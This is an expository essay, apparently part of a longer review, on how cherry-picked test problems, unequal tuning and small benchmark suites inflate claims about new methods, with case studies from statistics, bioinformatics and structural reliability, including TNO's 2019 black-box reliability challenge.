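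Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, list 20 questionable practices that can make a method look better than it is: seven in designing a comparison, eight in carrying it out and five in reporting it. They argue, without accusing researchers of malice, that people tend to interpret ambiguous information in their own favour and are good at justifying what they hoped to do anyway. They add that journals make this worse by preferring new methods that outperform existing ones. They also accept that many of the practices are harmless in themselves. Changing the test conditions, for example, helps researchers find out how a method works, and is a problem mainly when they report only the conditions that gave good results.

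### How much can selection achieve?

Two small calculations give an idea of the size of the effect. The first is about choosing problems. Take two equally good methods, each with a probability of 1/2 of doing better on any given problem, independently of the other problems. If the author of the new method fixes four problems in advance, it wins all four with probability (1/2)⁴, or 6%. Now suppose the author tries twelve problems and reports four. A clean sweep is then possible whenever the new method wins at least four of the twelve:

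P(at least 4 wins) = 1 − (1 + 12 + 66 + 220)/4096 ≈ 0.93.

The numbers in brackets count the ways of getting zero, one, two and three wins. An author who selects the problems can therefore report a clean sweep 93% of the time, though that result would be unusual for a fixed list. With probability 85%, both methods have at least four wins, so each method's author could publish a clean sweep for their own method from the same twelve results.

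Adding competitors makes it harder for a new method to come first on every reported problem, but an author can still produce that result by choosing which problems to report. If the new method and two competitors are equally good, the new method comes first on a given problem with probability 1/3. It then comes first on all of four fixed problems 1.2% of the time, but an author who tests twelve problems and picks which four to report can show it winning all four 61% of the time.

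The independence assumption matters because a method that wins one of twelve closely related problems will tend to win them all. In the extreme case, a method has probability 1/2 of winning all twelve whether or not the author selects the problems. Selection can help a method most when the problems are varied, although variety is otherwise a good property in a suite.

When authors leave out test problems, they probably do so unintentionally. An author may work on a method for two years, try a problem now and then, and remember the ones that made interesting figures when writing the paper.

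The second calculation is about choosing settings, so it is an example of suite overfitting rather than selection, which the first covered. Suppose a method has 20 equally good settings, meaning that they have the same average error over all problems of the relevant kind. On a single problem, each setting's error differs from that average by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 decades, independently across settings and problems. The author runs all 20 settings on five problems and keeps the one with the smallest mean error.

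A mean over five problems has a standard deviation of 0.5/√5, or 0.22 decades. The best of 20 independent normal values lies on average 1.87 standard deviations from their common mean, so the best of 20 equally good settings looks better than it is by about 0.42 decades, a factor of 2.6. This apparent gain disappears on new problems.

A competitor run only at its default setting does not benefit in this way. If the author had also tried 20 settings of the competitor, both methods would look about 0.42 decades too good, and the difference between them would be roughly right. Unequal tuning therefore distorts a comparison more than tuning itself does.

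In practice the errors are not independent. A problem that is hard for one setting is usually hard for the others, and this shared part of the error raises or lowers all 20 scores together, so it can't make any one of them stand out. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of two settings on the same problem, the apparent gain becomes

m σ √((1 − ρ)/n),

where σ is the standard deviation on a single problem, n is the number of problems, and m is the expected value of the largest of k independent standard normal variables, with k the number of settings.

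| Settings tried | Problems | Correlation ρ | Apparent gain (decades) | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0 | 0.42 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 5 | 0 | 0.56 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.21 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.13 | 1.4 |

Settings that differ only slightly probably have highly correlated errors, so an author may gain very little in this way from fine adjustments to a single constant. Trying quite different variants carries more risk of making the method look better than it is. Going from 20 variants to 100 raises the gain by only a third, whereas going from five test problems to 20 halves it.

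Correlation between problems has the opposite effect. Suppose a setting's luck on one problem partly carries over to the other four, with a correlation of 0.5, while different settings remain independent. Five problems then average out luck only as well as 1.7 independent ones would, and the apparent gain rises to 0.72 decades, a factor of 5. Some of this gain would reappear on new problems that resemble the original five, but not on other problems of the relevant kind. This could happen with a suite made up of variants of one familiar function.

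### Selection with real methods

These calculations assume methods of exactly equal quality. Several researchers have tried out what selection can do with actual ones.

Pawel and colleagues invented a method for the purpose. Their "adaptive importance elastic net" takes a standard regression technique, the elastic net, and reweights its penalties with the help of a random forest (a prediction method that combines many decision trees). They had no reason to expect an improvement on the data they planned to simulate. Before running the comparison, they registered a protocol with 128 scenarios, and under that protocol the new method performed almost identically to the ordinary elastic net. Then they began to adjust things:

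1. They changed the simulated data so that only a few variables mattered and one effect was nonlinear.
2. They removed the elastic net from the comparison.
3. They showed only the scenarios with few observed events for each variable.

After these three steps, the method looked better than its remaining competitors. Pawel and colleagues also gave excuses an author might use, namely that the remaining competitors still covered a range of flexibility and that journals want concise papers.

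*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), a paper about a collection of data sets for classifying time series, contains a similar exercise. In one figure, an idea that the paper calls vacuous has a lower error rate than the standard baseline on all twenty data sets shown, because those twenty were chosen to produce that result. The paper also quotes published work that reports results on 22 of the archive's data sets without explaining the selection. That selection may have been innocent, but an outsider has practically no way to find out.

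Choosing which data sets to report can reverse which of two well-known methods looks better. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) gives an example in which gradient boosting does better than logistic regression on average over 66 data sets, but an author who submits results on only the five data sets most favourable to logistic regression can claim the opposite.

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, ran 13 forecasting models on a collection of common data sets and looked for the subsets that suited each model best. With four data sets, which they say is what most studies report, six of the 13 models could come first and ten could reach the top three. With three data sets, seven could come first. With six, ten could still reach the top three, though Roque and colleagues estimate that going from three data sets to six cuts the risk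 of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. Some models were too weak to rank well on any selection.

The choice of data sets is only one of several choices an author makes. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, took an existing comparison of 13 methods for predicting patient survival on 18 cancer data sets. They considered nine ways to choose the data sets (all 18, or the half with larger or smaller values of some characteristic), two performance measures, four ways to fill in results when a method failed to run, and four ways to combine results across data sets. Together these give 288 possible analyses, any of which could appear in a paper without seeming unusual.

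Eight of the 13 methods ranked first in at least one of the 288 combinations of choices, and another four ranked as high as second. The remaining method, a reference that ignores all information about the individual patient, ranked as high as third. Ten of the methods ranked last or next to last in at least one combination. An author can find a good combination without searching all 288. When Nießl and colleagues changed one choice at a time, keeping whatever helped a given method most, eight methods reached their best possible rank and three more came within one place of it, nearly always after only one or two changes.

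The performance measure and the selection of data sets influenced the rankings most, and the treatment of failed runs influenced them least. This comparison was meant to be neutral, and its original authors weren't promoting a method of their own. Rankings can therefore depend on authors' choices even in a neutral comparison, though neutral authors lack the incentive to make every choice favor the same method.

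### Do published papers show the bias?

Boulesteix and colleagues surveyed articles on supervised classification (learning to assign cases to known classes) in seven journals between 2010 and 2012. They found 55 that compared methods on real data. Of these, 43 introduced a new method, and none of the 43 concluded that the new method was worse than existing ones. The other 12 only compared existing methods, and five of them named no clear winner.

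The figure of zero out of 43 is less damning than it sounds. Only about a third of the 43 claimed that their method was more accurate in general. The others claimed a more limited advantage, such as speed, or said only that it performed about as well as its competitors. Researchers also abandon ideas that don't work, so even honest authors would produce a literature in which every new method is at least respectable. But they decide which ideas to abandon using only a few data sets (the median was five), so some of the remaining methods will have survived by luck. Boulesteix and colleagues imagine ten teams who independently have the same useless idea. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing. One gets good results by luck, another tunes the method until it appears to work, and readers see two papers in favour and none against.

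Their remedy is the neutral comparison study, which they define by three conditions. The article's main aim is the comparison itself, not the introduction of a new method. The authors are reasonably neutral, which someone who published one of the methods six months earlier probably isn't. The authors also choose the methods, data sets and criteria in a rational way. By this definition, the comparison in a paper that introduces a method is only an illustration.

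Researchers can measure the bias by checking whether a method's early wins are repeated in neutral comparisons. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) did this in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, for methods that clean up raw data from a device for measuring chemical marks on DNA. They looked for pairs of methods that were compared both in the paper that introduced the newer method and in a later paper by people who had developed neither. The later paper could itself introduce a third method.

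In the introductory papers, the newer method won 18 of 19 comparisons, or 94.7%. In the later papers, it won 64.3% of 77, counting ties as half a win. At that rate, it would have won about 12 of the first 19 instead of 18. When Buchka and colleagues counted the parts of each paper separately, the figures were 83.2% and 61.2%, so authors do report some defeats in the details.

This is probably the most direct evidence of the bias, since each pair of methods serves as its own control. The 64% also shows real progress, because a new method no better than the old one should win only half the time. But the comparisons are few and overlap, so Buchka and colleagues could not calculate meaningful confidence intervals. The person who extracted the results knew which papers were which, and the count ignores the size of each win. The count also can't separate selective reporting from competent authors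 knowing their own method better than anyone else does, since either would produce a drop from 95% to 64%.

Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, tried to find the causes of this optimism by swapping test designs between papers. For each of two tasks, finding subtypes of cancer and detecting genes whose activity differs between groups, they took two methods from different papers with published code. They then tested each method with the data sets, competitors and criteria from the other paper. Three of the four methods did worse under the other paper's design.

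Some of the drops were large. The method SFMEB had the best median score in 13 of the 15 settings its own authors chose, but scored below every competitor in 17 of the other team's 24. The other team's method, MBCdeg, scored below every competitor in 10 of SFMEB's 15 settings. Changing the data had the largest effect for both tasks, and changing the competitors made little difference for the gene task.

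The fourth method, NEMO, held up well. Its authors had taken their test design from their own earlier comparison, which they intended as neutral, so they had less opportunity to fit the design to the method. But one success doesn't prove that the fixed design was the reason. Nießl and colleagues make the same point about all four results and do not assume that any of the authors had optimised their tests. SFMEB's original evaluation even seems to have understated its advantage, because an error in the code made some competitors look better than they were. Correcting the error increased SFMEB's lead in its own paper.

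Two newer reviews report high success rates for new methods but are harder to interpret. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan, 2026) examined 28 papers about filter methods for feature selection, which pick out useful variables before model fitting. The review counted a win when a paper's new methods beat every competitor on a data set.

| Papers from | Data sets (average) | Competitors (average) | Win rate |
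|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s and 2000s | 3.4 | 2.6 | 100% |
| 2020s | 11.0 | 7.7 | 68.5% |

The win rate would probably have fallen even if bigger tests did not expose exaggerated claims, because the newer methods had to beat three times as many competitors to score a win. In a regression, the numbers of data sets, competitors and new methods together accounted for a third of the variation in win rate, and Ebiele and colleagues treat the analysis as exploratory.

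*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviews variants of SMOTE, a popular way to balance a data set by creating artificial examples of a rare class. In the papers that introduced them, new variants beat plain SMOTE in 79% of the comparisons that had a winner. Independent studies found smaller gains once they used a strong learning algorithm and a well-chosen decision threshold. Much of the variants' apparent advantage seems to come from the choice of competitor. The variants may well be better than plain SMOTE, but Intharah and colleagues argue that the important question is whether they beat simpler remedies, such as giving the rare class more weight, and the review found no evidence that they do.

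### What about structural reliability?

No published study appears to have measured these effects in structural reliability. The evidence above comes from classification, forecasting, medical statistics and bioinformatics, so the claim that reliability papers exaggerate the merits of their new methods is an inference from those fields.

The inference is reasonable, since reliability researchers make the same choices under the same pressure to publish improvements. The problem could be worse in reliability because the usual test functions are so quick to evaluate that an author can change a constant and rerun everything in an afternoon. Pawel and colleagues point out that this ease of repetition gives researchers who run simulation studies much more freedom than those who have to collect data. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) notes that most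 studies with real data use only one or a few data sets, and largely the same ones. Likewise, if ten reliability papers all report success on the four-branch function, their results are far from being ten independent confirmations.

Other features of reliability comparisons could reduce the bias. Each problem has a correct answer, which an outsider can recompute if the function is simple, and the number of evaluations of g leaves little room for interpretation once the stopping rule is fixed. Some authors also report problems on which their own method did worse, as Kinnear and DiazDelaO did with their loan portfolio.

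Some methods have been tested under conditions that their developers didn't control. Moustapha and colleagues entered their preferred combination of techniques in a 2019 challenge organised by the Dutch research institute TNO, in which nine research groups estimated failure probabilities without seeing the limit-state functions. Measuring the bias would also require comparing each method's result in the challenge with what its authors had reported before.

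In recent work, developers still choose the problems used to test their own methods. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (2026) describes a system that chooses and runs a reliability method for a given problem. Its developers tested it on 20 problems that they wrote themselves and kept separate from the 150 training examples. This separation guards against a system that has merely memorised its examples, but it doesn't show how the system would do on problems written by someone with different ideas about what a reliability problem looks like. The evidence is limited in this respect, though nothing suggests that the developers chose easy problems.

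A swap like the one by Nießl and colleagues should be fairly easy in this field. Reliability researchers could take a dozen papers with published code, run each method on the other papers' problems, and count how often it keeps its advantage. Most of the test functions are short formulas, so the main difficulty would be getting other people's code to run.

### Is it fair to test a specialised method on its own problems?

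Authors can answer much of this criticism well, because no method is best for everything, and a method built for failure regions with several parts should be tested on such regions. Results on a single flat boundary would do little to show whether the method works. *Benchmarking in cluster analysis* (2018), a white paper, says that authors practically have to show that a new method wins somewhere, "as a kind of existential justification". *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) treats such studies as an early phase of research, for checking that a method basically works and looking for the conditions under which it fails. Stronger claims then have to wait for a neutral evaluation.

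The cross-design experiment partly supports this defence. Nießl and colleagues suggest that a method may do worse in later papers because the later authors have less experience with it or work in a different field of application. If the field is different, neither paper is wrong, because a method designed for one kind of data can be expected to do worse on another.

An author who selected favourable results afterwards would offer the same defence. Pawel and colleagues point out that their useless method looked best when there was little data for each variable, so they could have presented it in hindsight as a method for high-dimensional data. The paper would have looked just like one by an author who had set out to solve that problem. The defence is much stronger if the author named the intended kind of problem before seeing the results and reported every problem of that kind they tried.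 A registered protocol can document this, although Pawel and colleagues admit that nothing stops a researcher from experimenting first and registering afterwards.

The defence also requires that users can tell whether their problem is the kind the method is intended for. This is easy if the method specialises in problems with many inputs, because users can count the inputs. It is much harder if the method specialises in problems with several separate failure regions, because engineers often don't know how many regions their system has until they have solved the problem. They would have to use the specialised method as a precaution, so they need to know how much accuracy or efficiency they would lose by using it on problems that don't need it.

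Kinnear and DiazDelaO's loan portfolio allows a rough estimate of how many more evaluations their method can need. With 102 inputs, it had twice the relative spread of improved cross entropy, despite using more evaluations. If the spread falls with the square root of the number of evaluations, their method would need about seven times as many as improved cross entropy to match its spread. The extra evaluations may be worthwhile for an engineer who would otherwise risk an answer that is too low by a factor of 100. But the estimate comes from a single problem, and if Kinnear and DiazDelaO had left out this unfavourable example, readers would not have known that the method can need more evaluations.

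## Do method rankings survive a change of test problems?

A ranking of methods helps an engineer only if it also holds on problems outside the test suite. Comparisons of many methods on many problems can partly test this, since readers can see whether the order changes from one part of the suite to another. The largest such comparison in structural reliability is still the one by Moustapha and colleagues, who tested 39 strategies on 20 problems, nearly always with 15 repeats. They also ran two simulation methods without surrogates for reference, bringing the total to more than 12,000 analyses.

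### What the 20 problems cover

Moustapha and colleagues built each strategy from a surrogate, a sampling algorithm, a rule for choosing the next evaluation of g, and a stopping rule. Two of the surrogates were Kriging (Gaussian process regression) and PC-Kriging, which adds a polynomial trend. Combining each with three sampling algorithms, two selection rules and three stopping rules gave 36 strategies. The other three used polynomial chaos, a purely polynomial surrogate, with one selection rule and one stopping rule.

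Eleven of the problems come from a repository kept by TNO, and most of the others come from earlier papers. This table shows the number of problems by number of inputs and by reference probability.

| Inputs | Probability above 2·10⁻⁴ | Probability below 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 to 11 | 5 | 2 |
| 20 to 100 | 5 | 0 |

None of the suite's problems has a failure probability between 10⁻⁶ and 2·10⁻⁴, and none has both many inputs and a very rare failure. An engineer whose problem has 50 inputs and a failure probability near 10⁻⁵ would find nothing similar in the suite.

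### The winner depends on the criterion and the problem

Moustapha and colleagues ranked the strategies by three criteria: the number of evaluations of g (with inaccurate results in last place), the relative error in the reliability index β, and the product of the two, after dividing the number of evaluations by the median for that problem. For each criterion, they counted how often a strategy came close to the best result on the same problem and repeat, which meant within a factor of three for evaluations and a factor of ten for the error or the product.

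No strategy was best on every problem. The strategy that ranked best for number of evaluations and the one that ranked best for error both combined PC-Kriging with subset simulation, but they used different selection and stopping rules. The first stopped as soon as the reliability index β stabilized, while the second also required the surrogate's error bounds to be narrow.

They then split the suite at 20 inputs and at β = 3.5 (a failure probability of about 2.3·10⁻⁴) and made separate recommendations for each part. In the table, "deviation number" means evaluating g where the surrogate's prediction is smallest relative to its estimated error. "Bootstrap" means refitting the polynomial to resampled data and evaluating g where its predicted sign varies most across the refits.

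| Part of the strategy | Under 20 inputs | 20 to 100 inputs | β up to 3.5 | β above 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | PC-Kriging | Polynomial chaos | Either | PC-Kriging |
| Sampling algorithm | Subset simulation | Subset simulation | Subset simulation | Subset simulation |
| Selection rule | Deviation number | Bootstrap | Either | Deviation number |

Subset simulation is the only recommendation that stays the same throughout, and its lead over the other two sampling algorithms was slight. For a problem with 50 inputs and a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, the recommended method is polynomial chaos in the second column and PC-Kriging in the last. The suite contains no such problem, so it can't be used to determine which is right. For 20 or more inputs, Moustapha and colleagues also recommend a stopping rule based on error bounds when accuracy matters most, but they never ran a strategy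 that combines this rule with polynomial chaos.

Some of the patterns rest on very few problems. Importance sampling seemed to get worse in high dimension. When Moustapha and colleagues ran it without a surrogate, it failed on two of the five problems with 20 or more inputs and on two of the other 15. But one of those two high-dimensional problems has a limit state that is spherical in 99 of its 100 inputs, which would defeat sampling around a single design point regardless of dimension. Without that problem, the method failed on one of four high-dimensional problems, which is too few to establish a pattern. The group with β above 3.5 also has only five problems, and one of them, a frame with 21 inputs, barely qualifies with a β of about 3.51.

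Settings also affect rankings. Plain Monte Carlo on the surrogate did badly on the rarest failures, but Moustapha and colleagues had capped it at 10⁷ samples. At a failure probability of 1.31·10⁻⁷, that many samples contain about 1.3 failures on average.

They left out problems that change over time, dynamic problems, problems with several hundred inputs or more, and systems with several limit-state functions. They limited the suite to the kinds of problem that papers on active learning usually consider. This was sensible for comparing the methods in those papers, but it means the suite has the same gaps as that literature. They also call the problems representative of a wide range of real applications, which is harder to accept when only two of the 20 are finite-element models. Their recommendations are best read as advice for static problems with at most 100 inputs that resemble the published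 ones.

Marelli and Sudret, two of the paper's three authors, also helped develop PC-Kriging and the bootstrap rule, so the comparison does not fully meet Boulesteix and colleagues' standard of neutrality. There is no sign in the paper that they favoured their own methods, and their entry in TNO's blind challenge is a better check for such bias than their own test suite.

### Which orderings recur in other studies?

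*Benchmark Study on Reliability Estimation in Higher Dimensions of Structural Systems* describes a joint comparison that covers part of what Moustapha and colleagues left out. Its three high-dimensional problems have uncertain material properties, loads or both. The results appeared in 2006 and 2007, partly in separate articles by the developers of the competing methods. In *Application of subset simulation methods to reliability benchmark problems* (2006), Au, Ching and Beck reported that three variants of subset simulation were effective. In *Application of spherical subset simulation method and auxiliary domain method* (2007), Katafygiotis and Cheung reported that two methods of their own were efficient. The organisers, Schuëller and Pradlwarter, also took part. They wrote the benchmark's 2007 overview and co-wrote *Application of line sampling simulation method to reliability benchmark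 problems* (2007).

Fixing the problems in advance was an improvement because it stopped each team from choosing its own. But each team still tuned and ran its own method, and some methods cannot handle every problem. For instance, one of the variants that Au and colleagues tested applies only when the system has no uncertain properties. Three problems are also too few for a ranking. If two methods are equally good and the problems are independent, one of them will win all three a quarter of the time.

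Dos Santos and Beck (2014) had less at stake in their comparison, *A benchmark study on intelligent sampling techniques in Monte Carlo simulation*. (This is A. T. Beck, not the J. L. Beck who helped invent subset simulation.) They combined five sampling methods with three ways of generating the underlying random numbers and tested the 15 combinations on six problems. For lack of space, they printed results for only the three they considered most relevant. The table shows two of the methods with ordinary random numbers. "Error" is the deviation from the reference probability and "spread" is the estimated relative standard error.

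| Problem | Evaluations | Importance sampling: error (spread) | Subset simulation: error (spread) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with six inputs | 2,300 | 29% (6%) | 5% (47%) |
| Truss | 3,700 | 5% (3%) | 40% (32%) |
| Steel tower | 14,800 | 0.6% (1%) | 79% (20%) |

Subset simulation ranks first by error on the first problem, and importance sampling ranks first on the other two. Importance sampling ranks first by spread on all three. On the first problem, however, its error is about five times its spread, so chance is unlikely to explain the error. Dos Santos and Beck attribute the error to bias from the sampling distribution, which may have missed part of the failure region.

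Subset simulation's 5% error is probably luck. The printed estimates seem to come from single runs, because plain Monte Carlo on the tower gave 2.703·10⁻⁴, which is four failures in 14,800 samples. With a spread of 47%, an unbiased and roughly normal estimate falls within 5% of the correct value only about one time in twelve. When dos Santos and Beck generated the random numbers in the two other ways, subset simulation was off by 40% and 61% on the same problem, and importance sampling by 30% and 19%. The one reversal in the table might therefore disappear with more runs.

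Moustapha and colleagues rank subset simulation slightly ahead of importance sampling, while dos Santos and Beck's printed results mostly favour importance sampling. But the two studies used different versions of importance sampling. For the truss, which can fail in six ways, dos Santos and Beck used a sampling distribution with one component for each way. Moustapha and colleagues always sampled around a single design point, and they point out that other distributions may be better when an engineer knows of several failure regions. An engineer who does should probably follow dos Santos and Beck's older study here.

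Subset simulation has the most consistent record. It leads narrowly in one study, dos Santos and Beck report that it did well on all six problems, and its developers report that it worked on the high-dimensional benchmark. But if none of the suites includes a problem on which falling values of g lead away from the main failure region, their results will all overstate its performance in the same way.

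### Newer comparisons

The most detailed recent evidence is a preprint, Yeh (2026), *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*. Yeh changed only one part of an active-learning method, the search for the next point at which to evaluate g, and compared the variants on eleven problems with 2 to 100 inputs. Yeh fixed the main hypothesis and the statistical tests beforehand, though in an internal record rather than a public registry, and added some problems later.

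The hypothesis was that a hybrid of swarm search (in which many candidate points move towards the best ones found so far) and gradient search would do better than its competitors. In 110 comparisons of accuracy, the hybrid won 6, lost 40 and showed no significant difference in 64. Four of the six wins were against one competitor on two versions of the four-branch function. The hybrid beat that competitor every time on those functions, so reporting only those comparisons would have made the hybrid look consistently better.

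Two of Yeh's problems have 100 inputs, and plain swarm search performed very differently on them. On the first, its median error was between 1% and 2% when it chose several points at a time, which matched or beat most of the other methods. On the second, it gave probabilities 23 to 32 times too high and did worse than every other method. In the first problem, g depends on only two of the inputs, while in the second, a sum of 100 lognormal variables, all of them matter. Sorting problems by number of inputs, as Moustapha and colleagues did, would put both in the same group.

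Rankings can also reverse when only a setting changes. When both methods chose one point at a time on the four-branch function, gradient search badly underestimated at least one branch in all 20 runs, and a genetic algorithm did significantly better. When both chose eight points at a time, gradient search made this error in no runs and the genetic algorithm made it in 17.

Yeh then rescored some of the fitted surrogates on a fresh set of random samples, without changing the problems or refitting anything. The most accurate method stayed the same in only 12 of 35 combinations of problem and batch size. The gap between first and second place was usually much smaller than the change from one set of samples to another. However, all 46 statistically significant differences in accuracy kept their direction. It seems that, on a given problem, clear differences between methods are fairly stable but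 the top-ranked method often changes.

Moustapha and colleagues left out problems with several limit-state functions, which have a different set of competing methods. *Reliability analysis of arbitrary systems based on active learning* (2023) compares a new method with published results on two versions of the four-branch function. The versions differ in one constant, but the new method is compared with different competitors on each. On the standard version, where the constant is 7, the new method needed a median of 40 evaluations, compared with 61 for an earlier method that treated the four branches as one function. (The paper multiplies the 61 by four because each evaluation covers four branches.) On the version where the constant is 6, the competitors were designed for systems, and the paper notes that they are much more efficient than those on the standard version.

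*Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* uses a fixed rule to assign each of its 20 test problems to the category of method that suits it: FORM for eight, Monte Carlo for six and more advanced methods for the other six. If someone ranked the categories by the number of problems they suit, FORM would come first, but replacing two of the FORM problems with two that suit Monte Carlo would put Monte Carlo first.

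### Two checks on a table of results

Anyone with a full table of results can test how much a ranking depends on particular problems. Suppose a paper reports these mean errors, in decades, for three methods on six problems.

| Problem | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
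| 6 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.50 |
| **Mean** | **0.30** | **0.46** | **0.43** |

By mean error, A comes first, C second and B last.

Leaving out each problem in turn and recomputing the means shows whether the ranking depends on any single problem. Here it depends entirely on problem 6. The order stays the same when any one of the first five problems is left out, but without problem 6 the means are 0.28 for A, 0.23 for B and 0.42 for C, which moves B from last place to first.

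This is no reason to delete problem 6. If it is the only problem with several failure regions, B's error of 1.6 decades there may be the most important number in the table. The check shows the reader which problem to look at, and the choice between A and B then depends on whether the reader's own system might resemble that problem.

A reader can test the ranking by resampling the problems. This means drawing six problems at random from the original six, with replacement, so that some may repeat and others drop out, then recomputing the means and noting which method leads. When this is repeated a few thousand times in this example, A leads in about 70% of the resamples and B in about 30%. Problem 6 is absent from a third of them, since (5/6)⁶ ≈ 0.33, and B leads in nine-tenths of those. C never leads, because A beats it on every problem. A reader can therefore be fairly confident that A is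 better than C on problems of this kind, but not that A is better than B.

Resampling treats the problems as independent draws from the kind of problem the reader cares about. If four of the six were variants of the four-branch function, the result would look more certain than it should, and it would be better to draw or omit the four variants together. Neither check can show how the methods would rank on kinds of problem missing from the suite. For example, resampling the 20 problems of Moustapha and colleagues cannot produce one with 50 inputs and a failure probability of 10⁻⁶.

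Moustapha and colleagues report neither check, but they show how results vary across problems. They have published their code and examples, so others could run both checks.

### Why more repeats do not help

Repeating a run on the same problem shows how much a method's result varies by chance on that problem. It gives no information about how the method would do on a different one. Suppose the true difference in error between two methods varies from problem to problem with standard deviation τ, and that the difference measured in one pair of runs varies around the true value with standard deviation σ. With n problems and r repeats on each, the average difference has a standard error of

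√(τ²/n + σ²/(nr)).

More repeats reduce only the second term. If τ and σ are both 0.5 decades, 20 problems with 15 repeats each give a standard error of 0.115 decades. Raising the repeats to 1,500 per problem lowers it only to 0.112 decades.

In Moustapha and colleagues' comparison, the strategy that ranked first on number of evaluations came within five times the best result in 88% of about 300 runs. If those runs were 300 independent problems, the standard error would be about 2 percentage points. But if success depends mostly on the problem, there are effectively only 20 observations, and the standard error is about 7 points. The group of problems with 20 or more inputs would then provide only five observations.

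Spending the same computing time on more problems would be better. With the values above, 300 runs per method give a standard error of 0.058 decades when spread over 100 problems with three repeats each, half that of 20 problems with 15 repeats. This assumes that the 80 extra problems are not just the first 20 with different constants.

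## Does hiding the test problems prevent tuning to them?

Developers can't tune a method to problems that only the organisers have seen. Structural reliability researchers tried this kind of test in TNO's Black-box Reliability Challenge 2019. Rozsas and Slobbe (2019) made the problems and the software public afterwards in *Repository and Black-box reliability challenge 2019*.

The Black-box Reliability Challenge's *Introduction* criticises earlier comparisons for disclosing only the final results and letting analysts explore the problem unrealistically. An analyst who knows the formula for g can plot it, find the design points and then choose settings, which an engineer with a slow finite-element model cannot do.

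The organisers took the idea from BBComp, an optimisation contest that Ilya Loshchilov and Tobias Glasmachers ran from 2015 to 2019. Its participants looked for the lowest value of a function they couldn't see. They knew only the number of variables, the bounds on each and the number of evaluations allowed. Each participant had one entry and one attempt, and most tracks contained 1,000 problems.

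### How the challenge worked

The limit-state functions stayed on TNO's server from March to December 2019, while participants ran their methods on their own computers. A participant went through these steps:

1. Register by email, once only, alone or as part of a single team.
2. Download the probability distributions of the inputs for every problem.
3. Send the server one or more input vectors and receive the value of g for each. For a system with several components, the server returned a value for each component and one for the system, but not the rule that combined them.
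4. Stop after at most 10,000 evaluations per problem.
5. Submit an estimate of the reliability index β. The Black-box Reliability Challenge's *Quick start* also urged participants to submit intermediate estimates, so that the organisers could compare how quickly methods converged.

According to the Black-box Reliability Challenge's *Server interaction* page, the server responded to a submission only with a diagnostic message, such as a warning. Participants therefore did not learn how close their answers were to the correct ones. The server also logged every input and every returned value.

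The Black-box Reliability Challenge's *Challenge problems* page lists three tutorial problems with no cap on evaluations, 16 hidden problems with a single limit-state function and 11 hidden system problems. The organisers wanted sets of distinctly different problems on which different methods should excel. Some functions relied on numerical algorithms that could fail to converge, so methods had to cope with the server returning no usable number.

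One problem appeared in both sets. The third tutorial problem, a system with three inputs, was also the second hidden system problem. Anyone could get around the cap on this problem by using the public test account to evaluate it without limit.

### What secrecy prevented

Nobody could have built the importance sampler from the first section, with its narrow clusters at twelve known design points, for this challenge. Its developer would have had no formula for locating the points and no reference probability for adjusting the clusters. Participants also had no say in which problems or competitors the organisers included. The organisers limited each person to one registration to stop anyone from entering ten versions of a method and later reporting the best, but they relied on fair play, according to the Black-box Reliability Challenge's *Participation* page.

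Groups could still choose which results to submit. A group counted as a participant in a problem only if it submitted a result for that problem, so it could use its evaluations, distrust the answer and submit nothing. The organisers could have spotted this in the server's log, but readers of the results could not.

Hidden problems may also have been published before. After the Black-box Reliability Challenge, the organisers opened its *Reliability problems* page, which gives a source for every problem, and many of the sources are earlier papers on reliability methods. One hidden problem has an input with mean 78,064 and standard deviation 11,710, and another with mean 0.0104. Participants could download these numbers, and anyone who had worked with the function before might well have recognised them. The challenge also included Breitung's piecewise linear function. Its two standard normal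 inputs are too common to identify it, but a participant who suspected it could have confirmed the guess with a handful of evaluations. There is no evidence that anyone did this, but new problems would have ruled it out.

### Who chooses the problems and the entrants?

Hiding the test problems does not make a suite representative. Of the 27 hidden problems, 21 are explicit formulas, 12 have two inputs, and only four have 20 or more inputs. Five have failure probabilities above 1%, so plain Monte Carlo could estimate them within the cap with a relative standard error of 10% or less. The challenge included a finite-element system with 225 inputs, more than most authors attempt, but most of its problems look much like the familiar ones.

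In their answers to entrants' questions on the BBComp site, Loshchilov and Glasmachers wrote that any choice of problems almost unavoidably biases the results arbitrarily, and that other people would probably have chosen differently. They aimed to match the problems for which practitioners really need such methods, and they expected the remaining bias to be small. While competitions were running, the organisers refused to reveal how they had selected the functions, so entrants had to take these claims on trust. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) makes the more general point that a performance comparison always holds only "with respect to the given benchmark suite".

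Entrants also choose whether to take part, so a method that none of the nine groups in the reliability challenge used received no score. BBComp allowed manual and interactive methods, and its organisers described it as a competition of participants rather than a comparison of algorithms. The same caution applies to the TNO challenge, because an analyst could look at the returned values and change approach. A skilled team can get a good answer from a mediocre method, so an engineer who later uses the method without that team may not get equally good results.

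### What the published results show

The Black-box Reliability Challenge's *Results* page has three plots that show each submitted reliability index against a horizontal line at the reference value. Two of them also show the number of evaluations used to compute each index. Readers can see how far each estimate was from the reference, but TNO removed the participants' names.

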